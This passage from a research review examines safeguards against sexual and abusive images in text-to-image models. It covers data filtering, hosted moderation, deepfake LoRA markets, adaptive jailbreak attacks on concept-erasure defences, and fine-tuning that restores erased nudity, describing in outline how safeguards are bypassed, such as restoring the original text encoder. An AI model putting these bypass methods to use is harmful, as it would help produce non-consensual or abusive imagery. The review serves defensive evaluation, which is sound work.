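where $t_1$ is the time spent modifying the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $Q$ the number of images needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. Users of a hosted service usually can't modify the model, so its operator has to make $Q$ very large. Someone who has the weights can bring $Q$ down by spending some time on $t_1$. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues therefore want modification to take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

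### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Users complained on Reddit that the new version was bad at sexual content, celebrities and artists' styles. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later counted the models that users had fine-tuned from each version and shared on Civitai, the most popular site for such models. The table shows how many were tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", which mostly means sexual) and the ratio of tagged to untagged models.

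| Base model | Adult images filtered out? | NSFW models | NSFW models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The 2.x versions have about 200 times fewer NSFW models than the 1.x versions, mostly because they are less popular overall. The ratios imply about 930 other models for 2.x, compared with about 76,000 for 1.x. Relative to these other models, the number of NSFW models fell by a little more than half. Some people probably abandoned 2.0 because of the filter, as one Reddit user said, so the filter is probably partly responsible for the unpopularity too. But 2.0 also had a new text encoder, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes like this may have contributed.

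They think Stability AI resumed training on sexual images with Stable Diffusion XL. The model's technical report doesn't cover this, and they infer it partly from the rise in NSFW models, so XL isn't independent evidence that filtering works.

The 186 models show that some users retrained 2.x to make sexual content. Most had little reason to, because version 1.5 was still available and needed no such training. The filter was also imperfect, since researchers later got sexually explicit images from the 2.x models without retraining them, according to Creţu and colleagues.

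### A controlled test of filtering

Creţu and colleagues studied how to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. To isolate the effect of filtering, they trained pairs of models from scratch that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. Removing only illegal images from the data isn't enough, because a model trained on images of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if no training image did. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend keeping children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

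Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, for legal and ethical reasons. They removed pictures of children from two datasets, CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34.3 million), but kept pictures of glasses. They then tried to make models trained on the filtered data generate children wearing glasses.

The first difficulty was that no filter caught every picture of a child. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors, and the best found 93.9 per cent of the children in a CC3M sample but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. They estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M after filtering, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. A filtered dataset of billions of images would still contain millions of pictures of children.

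With ordinary prompts, a user of the filtered CC3M model needed 12 images for a 95 per cent chance of getting a child with glasses, which implies a success rate of about 22 per cent per image. For LAION-Face the number was 9. An automated search for better prompts lowered these numbers to 9 for CC3M and 7 for LAION-Face. Filtering did make the children look older, with human raters judging them to be about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models.

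Brief LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children undid most of this effect. The filtered CC3M model then needed only one more image than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed no more, although the children still looked two or three years older.

#### Perfect filtering

These results could just mean that the filter let too much through. To test a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have seen because the character first appeared after the model was trained. Neither its name nor 20 descriptions produced a recognizable picture. After LoRA fine-tuning on 200 images, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. A scrambled name worked in 85 of 100 attempts once they had also trained the text encoder, so the success wasn't due to the name containing "gatito", the Spanish word for kitten.

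This supports the claim about prompts, at least for a specific character, and fits Pham and colleagues' finding that textual inversion works less well for things missing from the training data. It also shows that having to teach an open-weight model a missing concept may offer little protection. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already generate cats and cartoons, so Sprigatito was a fairly small addition. Nudity may be a small addition too, but Creţu and colleagues didn't test that. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Tests of one proxy and one Pokémon are too few to support "none" as a general conclusion, but they make it hard to argue that filtering alone stops a motivated user.

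Filtering can also make a model worse at drawing harmless images. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds with a visible face contain children. Developers could remove broader categories, and one earlier team removed all people from its training data. Creţu and colleagues report that the resulting model couldn't be prompted to draw people, even in harmless images, which few users would accept.

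Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose a weight-editing method for erasing concepts in *HOSE*, group data cleaning with external filters as "surface-level patches" that users can get around through prompts or fine-tuning. They also consider retraining on clean data too expensive for large models. The fine-tuning objection applies equally to weight edits, including their own. The cost objection is a good one for models that already exist, but a developer about to train a new model has to pay for the training anyway, so filtering adds only the cost of checking the images.

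### Filters and rules on hosted services

A hosted service can check each prompt and each generated image, suspend users, and update its filters when somebody finds a way past them. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion, and kept it on its own servers. It filtered the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, screened the output and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people at scale, while Stable Diffusion 1.x became a standard tool for doing so. This comparison somewhat overstates how well DALL-E 2's safeguards worked, because from August 2022 people who wanted such images had an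 easier alternative.

Hosting lets an operator prevent misuse, but the operator has to choose to do so. xAI deliberately allowed sexual content in its hosted image generator, Grok. From late December 2025, users applied its editing feature to photographs of real people, and it produced as many as 7,751 sexualized images in an hour.

The model-sharing company Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", free demos that let anyone run a model in a browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports on the most widely used Spaces and on others that the organization set up to see what people would ask for. Of the requests it monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The models were running on a company's servers, where filters could have worked, but only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. Two days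 after the report, in a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a senator asked Hugging Face what review such tools go through before they become public.

### What developers of open-weight models report

The most detailed recent account is *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) by Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. It describes how the company combined data filtering, safety tuning and tests before release for FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models. The company filtered nudity, pornography and known child abuse images out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress what remained. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models before, during and after this tuning.

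Cinder used about 3,800 prompts to try to obtain child abuse imagery or intimate images of people without their consent. The prompts included direct requests, requests hidden in an innocent context or coded spelling, attempts to assemble a forbidden picture from harmless parts, and requests to alter a supplied photograph. Human labellers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and safety tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints.

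Black Forest Labs had already filtered the training data for those earlier checkpoints, so the second figure also shows that filtering left much for safety tuning to remove. The company doesn't report how the models would have done without filtering. It published the rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell what share of the prompts succeeded.

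Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", including by LoRA fine-tuning. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. That is plausible, but the company gives no measurements to support it.

The company also relies on licences. Its largest FLUX.2 model is free for non-commercial use, and users must accept the licence on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page before downloading the weights. The licence bans unlawful uses and requires deployers to run filters. But two of the smaller models have the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no such conditions. Black Forest Labs expects its small models to be the most widely used on people's own computers. They also had the fewest vulnerabilities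 in Cinder's tests, which matters because nobody can check whether a private user keeps a filter on.

Black Forest Labs (2026) put FLUX 3 on the European market in July 2026, so FLUX.2 is no longer its newest model. Still, few developers have published as much as the company did about FLUX.2. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators and wrote to all the developers. None mentioned safety tuning against non-consensual sexual images, and none described testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. Only two gave any sign of filtering sexual images from the training data.

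One of those two was Alibaba, whose report on Wan 2.1 has one sentence about filtering. The Wan 2.x family nevertheless accounted for 62 per cent of the NSFW video models that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41 per cent of the other video models. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether the filter was weak or whether users trained the model on content it had not seen.

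### How many harmful fine-tunes people share

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. These models were made to imitate real people and had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Some creators said they had trained their models on as few as 20 pictures, and the training runs on a good home computer. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

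Hawkins and colleagues also labelled popular variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They identified 2,083 that imitated real people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Such models made up 29 per cent of the FLUX.1 variants and 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants.

Not all of these models are for sexual images. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and very few had an explicit tag. But Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so creators had a reason to hide that purpose. A LoRA of this kind mainly teaches the base model a person's face, and whether the two together can make sexual pictures of that person depends largely on the base model. Filtering sexual images out of the base model's training data could therefore make misuse harder, even if it doesn't stop users from adding faces.

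Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used Civitai's own label for models of real people and counted a very similar total of 33,804, about 15 per cent of all add-on models on the site. They could identify 16,078 different individuals. They also found that the share of pictures on Civitai with a mature or sexual rating rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024.

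People also pay for such models. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied the bounties that Civitai users offer for commissioned work and found that most were for a LoRA. Buyers get a reusable, shareable tool that changes the model's guardrails through fine-tuning, so they don't need a clever prompt.

### What the sharing platforms did

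In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content and made models of real people harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Civitai still lost its credit card processor in May, and then banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also cites new laws as a reason for that ban.

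Many of the models moved elsewhere. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found a sudden mass migration to an archive site, CivArchive, the day after the April rules. Kamachee and colleagues report that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on the message board 4chan in July and August, which may have been another effect of the ban.

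In the broadest count so far, Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for image models openly advertised for purposes the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 by May 2026, counting copies and different versions separately, and 76 per cent were for sexual content. About 41 per cent were mirrored on another site, and about 12 per cent were still available after the site they came from banned them.

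In this count, 935 models imitate real people, far fewer than the 34,000 or so on Civitai before its ban. The ban may not explain the whole difference, because the search relied on keywords and creators' descriptions of their models. The search found only 621 models of any harmful kind on Hugging Face, so either Hugging Face had removed most of the 5,000 re-uploads or the search had missed them. The ban clearly made these models harder to find on the largest site, but how much it reduced their use is unknown, because nobody can track what people do with copies they have already downloaded.

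*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, found 864 LoRAs of specific people in circulation. It recommends that platforms concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting them afterwards leaves the copies in place.

### When an unsafe model is already public

A safeguard in one model can't do much to stop people who can easily use another. The effort that someone needs to make a forbidden image is, roughly,

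$$\min(\text{effort to break the safe model},\ \text{effort to use an unsafe one})$$

A user who wants Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 without safety tuning can download the original instead of breaking a safety-tuned copy. Suppose breaking the copy takes 10 hours and the download takes 10 minutes. A defence that raises the 10 hours to 1,000 still leaves the user with 10 minutes of work. Filtering a later model's training data has the same limit, because users can keep using version 1.5, as some did.

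Safety tuning can add more protection when a developer never releases the untuned weights. Users who want harmful images must then defeat the new model's safety tuning or settle for an older or weaker model. This added protection shrinks as the unsafe alternatives get better. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test competitors' models to judge how much risk its own release would add to what was already available.

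Kamachee and colleagues call one version of this reasoning the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and they reject it as a reason for developers to do nothing. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the easiest tool refuses. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though the material was still online. The comparison supports making unsafe models harder to find more directly than it supports safety tuning, which leaves other models as easy to find as before.

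Safety tuning also protects people who aren't looking for harmful images. Someone who types an ordinary prompt, or a company that builds a children's drawing app, benefits from a model that rarely produces nudity by accident, even if the unsafe original is still available for download. But the company loses that benefit if fine-tuning the model on its own harmless pictures undoes the safety tuning.

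## Whether resistance to adversarial prompts holds when the attacker adapts

When prompts fitted to the original model fail on the tuned one, other prompts may still succeed. Write $u(\theta, p)$ for the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ draws an unsafe picture for the prompt $p$. In a transferred attack, the attacker finds a prompt $p_0$ that works well on the original weights, then tries it on the tuned weights $\theta_1$. Whatever the result,

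$$u(\theta_1, p_0) \le \max_p\, u(\theta_1, p)$$

Safety depends on the right-hand side, and a transferred attack may fall far below it. An adaptive attacker searches on $\theta_1$ directly and usually gets closer. But no search covers every prompt, so an adaptive attack also gives only a lower bound.

Successful and failed attacks therefore deserve different weight. The MMA attack produced unsafe images from T2I-SPO, a preference-tuned model, for 30 per cent of prompts. That shows a weakness in T2I-SPO, whichever model the prompts came from. A low success rate is convincing evidence of resistance only if the attack searched thoroughly for prompts that work.

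### What the tests of preference-tuned models tried

| Tuned model | Attack | Aimed at the tuned model? | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | Ring-A-Bell | No, ready-made prompts | 95 prompts for nudity, 250 for violence |
| DUO | SneakyPrompt | No, optimized on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 200 prompts |
| DUO | Concept Inversion | Yes | One learned vector, added to many prompts |
| DUO | UnlearnDiffAtk | Yes, by the attack's design | Not stated |
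| AlignGuard | MMA, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt, P4D | Not stated | Not stated |
| CePU | Four fixed collections of prompts | No | One fixed set per attack |

Park and colleagues say clearly where the prompts and vectors for the first three attacks came from, but not how many images they generated per prompt. They report the UnlearnDiffAtk result only as points on a graph. Concept Inversion is the most demanding of the first three attacks, and DUO mostly blocked it.

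Ring-A-Bell and MMA search for prompts by matching vectors from the text encoder, which DUO and AlignGuard leave unchanged because they tune the denoiser. Rerunning either attack on a model tuned this way therefore repeats the original search, unless the attacker also generates pictures and keeps the prompts that work. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion use the denoiser, so they can adapt to what the tuning changed.

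### The same attacks on erased models

Adaptive attacks on erasure methods are much better documented. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased. They generated one picture for each of 142 prompts from I2P and counted an attack as successful if NudeNet detected an exposed body part. Some figures come from earlier papers with the same set-up. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the average includes the ordinary prompts.

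| Method | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.1 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 26.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 48.8 |
| RECE | 15.5 | 13.4 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 39.8 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 7.8 | 29.6 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| CPE | 3.5 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 30.3 | 17.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 8.8 |

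Testing a defense against a single attack can be misleading. Ring-A-Bell never succeeded against CPE, but P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk each succeeded with about a third of the prompts. Against RECE, Ring-A-Bell succeeded slightly less often than ordinary prompts, while P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which use the denoiser, succeeded four times as often as ordinary prompts.

These figures also cast doubt on AlignGuard's low IP under P4D. In that test, P4D did little or no better than plain prompts, even on ESD-u and the untuned model. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, P4D raised ESD's rate from 14 to 75 per cent and succeeded every time on the untuned model. The two tests use different model versions, harm categories and classifiers, so some gap is expected. But an attack that does no better than plain prompts on an undefended model is probably a weak version of that attack. AlignGuard may well resist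 a stronger version, but this experiment is poor evidence that it does.

In *ReLAPSe*, Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write adversarial prompts using feedback from the attacked model's denoiser. The prompts recovered erased concepts from models treated with several unlearning methods.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Apart from ESD, all the erasure methods in the table use adversarial training. The developer plays the attacker during tuning, in two alternating steps:

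$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; L_{\mathrm{adv}}(c;\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{erase}}(\theta; c^*)$$

The first step finds an input vector $c^*$ that still makes the current model generate the concept, usually by minimizing the denoising error on pictures of the concept, as in textual inversion. The second step changes the weights so that $c^*$ no longer works. Repeating the two steps should block such inputs one after another.

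How much this helps depends on how thorough the simulated search is. RECE uses three adversarial vectors and takes a few seconds, and it did only a little better than ESD. AdvUnlearn uses 800 and took Yin and colleagues 19.5 hours. STEREO took 40 minutes.

How well a method resists attack also depends on the kind of search the attacker uses. When Yin and colleagues ran Concept Inversion on four of these methods, it succeeded in 5.6 per cent of cases against STEREO, 57.8 per cent against AdvUnlearn, 59.9 per cent against S-GRACE and 71.1 per cent against R.A.C.E. STEREO's training already includes vectors from Concept Inversion. It appears weaker than AdvUnlearn when tested only with UnlearnDiffAtk, but Concept Inversion succeeds against it about a tenth as often. A preference-tuned model that resists one adaptive attack could likewise fail under another.

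#### S-GRACE

S-GRACE, Yin and colleagues' own method, tries to make the simulated search cheap without making it weak. Measuring the denoising error accurately means averaging over many timesteps and noise draws. With only one draw, the search tends to find a vector that suits that draw and represents the concept poorly. S-GRACE keeps the single draw but adds a term that holds the vector close to the concept's meaning:

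$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(c) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(T(c), T(c_0))\big)$$

Here $T$ is the original text encoder, $c_0$ is the concept's own vector, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The erasure step then trains the text encoder to move $c$ away from the concept without moving it too far from its original meaning, and to keep its output for related harmless prompts the same.

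The whole process takes four minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time without the extra term and 12.7 per cent with it. When Yin and colleagues instead removed either of the terms that limit the erasure step, the attack never succeeded, but FID rose from 15 to about 90, and they note that a model that can't draw coherent pictures is "trivially robust".

S-GRACE did much worse on broader harms. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 37.6 per cent of the time for violence and 73.5 per cent for illegal activity, although ordinary prompts for illegal activity succeeded only 12.2 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues looked at pictures made from the vectors that S-GRACE had trained against. The pictures for nudity showed nudity, but those for violence and illegal activity had drifted away from the concept, so training against those vectors did little to stop a real attack. On the newer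 Stable Diffusion XL, they measured nudity using only ordinary prompts.

#### Distorting Embedding Space

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, a paper from NeurIPS 2025, also tune the text encoder, but without simulating an attacker. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), gives each unsafe prompt a new destination. From a collection of safe prompts it picks the one whose vector $s^*$ is least similar to the unsafe prompt's vector, then subtracts some of the direction $n$ that stands for nudity:

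$$t = s^* - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

DES training moves the unsafe prompt's vector toward $t$, keeps the vectors of safe prompts roughly where they were, and gives the word "nudity" the same vector as an empty prompt. Ahn and Jung expect this to work on unseen adversarial prompts, because such prompts have to lie near ordinary unsafe ones to have any effect. Their measurements support this, since the vectors of adversarial prompts pointed partly toward nudity before DES and away from it afterwards.

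On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ready-made prompts from four attacks succeeded 0.52 per cent of the time on average against DES and 1.44 per cent against AdvUnlearn. On FLUX.1, a much newer model, the average fell from 56.4 per cent without a defence to 8.9 per cent (the abstract gives 9.47). The main experiments with adaptive attacks cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5. The next table compares the success rates, in per cent, of ready-made prompts and adaptive versions of the same attacks.

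| Method | MMA, ready-made | MMA, adaptive | Ring-A-Bell, ready-made | Ring-A-Bell, adaptive | UnlearnDiffAtk, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 73.9 | 73.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| UCE | 33.3 | 33.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 67.6 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 8.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 60.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| DES | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 18.3 |

UCE and ESD do not change the text encoder, and the "adaptive" versions of MMA and Ring-A-Bell have exactly the same success rates against them as the ready-made prompts. This is expected if these attacks use only the encoder, and the same would apply to DUO and AlignGuard. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the denoiser, succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time against both UCE and ESD.

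Against DES, adapting MMA made it more than four times as successful, though it still rarely worked. Adapting Ring-A-Bell made it slightly less successful, probably because Ring-A-Bell first extracts a direction for nudity from the encoder, and that direction no longer represents nudity after DES. An attacker could instead extract the direction from the original encoder, which is public, and then search on the tuned encoder. An adaptive attacker can therefore sometimes do better than rerunning a standard attack on the defended model.

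DES resists attacks well for a method that trains in about 90 seconds, but its 18.3 per cent result under UnlearnDiffAtk is a better guide to its robustness than the 0.52 per cent in the abstract. DES, S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn all put the safeguard in the text encoder, which is a weakness in open-weight models because users can replace that encoder. Yin and colleagues moved their tuned encoder into three other models, where it also reduced nudity. A user can likewise put the original encoder back, which undoes the defence without any training.

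### Comparing results across papers

Concept Inversion succeeded against AdvUnlearn 57.8 per cent of the time in Yin and colleagues' test but only 6.2 per cent in Ahn and Jung's. The base models differ slightly (versions 1.4 and 1.5), but that can hardly explain a ninefold gap. Ahn and Jung's version of the attack was much weaker than UnlearnDiffAtk even on the undefended model, where it succeeded 35.1 per cent of the time, compared with 95.8 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk. The 5.8 per cent success rate they report for Concept Inversion against DES is therefore weak evidence of how DES would fare against Yin and colleagues' version.

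A shared test could remove some of these differences. *JailbreakDiffBench* (ICCV 2025) uses the same five attacks, ten image generators and definitions of success throughout. The attacks are MMA, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and two that use a language model to rewrite the request. The generators range from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Its three measures define success differently, so the same attack can have very different rates. The bypass rate counts prompts that get past the filters on text and images. The attack success rate also requires an automatic judge to find the picture harmful, and the human-verified rate requires people to agree with the judge. For example, if 60 of 100 prompts pass the filters, the judge marks 30 of the resulting pictures as harmful, and people confirm 24, the rates are 60, 30 and 24 per cent. The human-verified rate removes the judge's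 false alarms but still leaves out any harmful pictures that the judge missed.

The choice of prompts also affects the results, because prompts that never produce a harmful picture lower the measured rate for every model, tuned or not. The benchmark's developers found that many I2P prompts were about copyrighted content rather than sex or violence, so they filtered the set and re-sorted the remaining prompts. Definitions of harm also vary. One of the benchmark's image checkers is instructed to treat pictures of famous politicians as unsafe, but neither NudeNet nor Q16 is designed to detect such pictures.

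*JailbreakDiffBench* mainly tests filters and leaves unlearning defences to future work, so it can't yet rank AlignGuard against AdvUnlearn or DES.

### What classifier errors do to a rate of 0.07

Alam and colleagues checked their pair of classifiers, NudeNet and LlavaGuard, against the majority vote of three people on 250 pictures. The F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.87. The classifiers wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe pictures and missed 11 per cent of the unsafe ones. They did worst on violence, where the figures were 14 and 17 per cent.

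If $t$ is the true share of unsafe pictures, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $b$ the miss rate, the measured rate $r$ is

$$r = t(1-b) + (1-t)\,a \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With a false-alarm rate $a$ of 0.10, a model that never produced an unsafe picture would still have a measured rate of 0.10. AlignGuard's measured rate on plain prompts is 0.07, which would imply a negative true rate, so the classifiers must have raised fewer false alarms in AlignGuard's test. This is quite possible, because Liu and colleagues used Q16 with NudeNet, and the number of false alarms depends on the pictures.

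Liu and colleagues' data give a better idea of the false-alarm rate. In their comparison of prompt sets, 3,000 everyday captions had an IP of 0.06. Some of the flagged pictures may really have been unsafe, but most were probably false alarms. The table gives the true rate for several possible values of $a$, with $b$ at 0.11. The measured rates are for AlignGuard on plain prompts, AlignGuard under Ring-A-Bell, and the untuned model on plain prompts.

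| False-alarm rate | Measured 0.07 | Measured 0.12 | Measured 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.573 |
| 0.03 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 0.558 |
| 0.06 | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.542 |
| 0.10 | impossible | 0.025 | 0.519 |

Classifier errors hardly affect the conclusion that AlignGuard made the model much safer on ordinary prompts, because the untuned model's unsafe rate stays above 0.5 throughout. But they matter a great deal for small differences. Ring-A-Bell multiplies AlignGuard's unsafe rate by 1.7 if the classifier makes no false alarms, but by six, from about 1 to 7 per cent, if it wrongly flags 6 per cent of safe images. AlignGuard could therefore be safer on ordinary prompts than its IP indicates, but also more sensitive to attack.

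The calculation assumes that the classifiers make errors at the same rate on every set of pictures, which is unlikely. Attacks can produce strange images, and in DUO's case completely corrupted ones. Nobody has measured how often NudeNet misses nudity in such pictures, or detects it where there is none.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would start from the exact weights the developer plans to release. The attacker would know the defence and could search through both the text encoder and the denoiser. For a preference-tuned model, the test would include at least UnlearnDiffAtk or P4D for typed prompts and Concept Inversion for learned vectors. The testers would first run the same attacks on the untuned model to show that their implementations work. They would also try ready-made prompts and count the most successful attack for each starting prompt, since adapting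 an attack sometimes weakens it.

Better tests would measure how the success rate grows with the number of searches and pictures allowed per prompt, because a real attacker can keep trying. They would also need many prompts. If an attack fails on all of $n$ independent prompts, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the 142 prompts in Yin and colleagues' test, that upper limit would be about 2 per cent.

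To check the classifiers, people would label a random sample of the pictures the tuned model produced under attack, including ones the classifiers had passed as safe. They would label corrupted pictures separately from normal, safe ones. The testers would also run the classifiers on the tuned model's pictures for harmless prompts to estimate the false-alarm rate, and measure image quality on the same weights.

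Of the tests on preference-tuned models, DUO's Concept Inversion test comes closest to an adaptive attack, but it covers only one learned-vector attack and relies on automatic judges. Liu and colleagues planned to release AlignGuard's code and models, which would let other researchers run UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion on those models without repeating the safety tuning.

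## How much later fine-tuning brings unsafe images back

Fine-tuning changes every model, whether or not anyone has tuned it for safety, so an unsafe rate measured afterwards needs something to compare it with. Let $b$ be a safety-tuned model's unsafe rate before fine-tuning, $a$ its rate afterwards, and $u$ the rate of the untuned model after fine-tuning on the same pictures. The share of its safety that the model has lost is then

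$$\frac{a-b}{u-b}$$

A value of 0 means the model has kept all its safety, and 1 means it is as unsafe as if it had never been safety-tuned. Few studies report all three rates.

### Nudity after training on cartoons

Kim and colleagues, who proposed Modular LoRA, do report all three, for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned versions treated with ESD and SDD on three sets of anime-style pictures, which they checked by hand for exposed body parts. The Pokémon set contains no people, the Naruto set shows characters from that series, and the Danbooru set contains users' drawings from a website, some of them suggestive. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of prompts.

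| Model | How the user trains | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | All weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD | LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD | All weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD | LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The model without safety tuning produced slightly less nudity after each fine-tuning run, so the cartoons weren't teaching it to draw naked people. The safety-tuned models all produced more nudity. They lost 18 to 41 per cent of their safety after fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures, and 43 to 71 per cent after fine-tuning on the Danbooru pictures.

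When nudity returns after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, the model can't have learned it from those pictures. This is stronger evidence that nudity had stayed in the weights than a successful textual inversion would be, because in textual inversion the attacker supplies examples of the forbidden content. The Danbooru results are weaker evidence, since the model might have learned some of what it needed to generate nudity from suggestive drawings.

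NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, and Kim and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences. But if the anime style were causing false detections, the untuned model's rate should have gone up too.

After fine-tuning, some of the nudity returns even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On a set of harmless prompts, NudeNet flagged 14 per cent of the untuned model's pictures and 1 per cent of the ESD-treated model's. Full fine-tuning on Naruto pictures raised the ESD model's rate to 11 per cent. Adding a user LoRA trained on Danbooru raised the SDD model's rate from 1 to 19 per cent. A company that adapts a safety-tuned model for its customers could therefore have this problem even if no customer tries to misuse the model.

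#### How soon it happens

Kim and colleagues generated pictures at intervals during fine-tuning and saw nudity return quickly, before the pictures gradually came to resemble the anime drawings. They suspect the weights first move back toward the original model and then adapt to the drawings.

Training on just five Pokémon pictures was enough to raise the unsafe rate, which rose early and then levelled off. With all 848, it kept rising for longer, and in some SDD runs NudeNet's classifier flagged as many as 70 per cent of the generated images as unsafe. This classifier judges whole images and flags more of them than the detector used for the table above. Stopping training early may therefore not protect users, who would want to continue until the model had learned the style.

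Kim and colleagues trained two LoRAs on the same five photographs of sneakers, one with the safety tuning attached to the model and one without it. They then added each LoRA to the original Stable Diffusion, which has no safety tuning. The first LoRA produced harmful pictures 62 per cent of the time and the second 32 per cent. The first had apparently also learned to counteract the safety tuning, which made harmful pictures more likely even when the tuning was absent.

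#### Where the safety tuning sits

In another comparison on Pokémon pictures, Kim and colleagues varied how the developer had applied ESD as well as how the user trained. When the developer had changed all the weights and the user trained a LoRA, the share of pictures showing exposed body parts rose only from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent. When both used LoRAs, it rose from 0.7 to 5.8 per cent.

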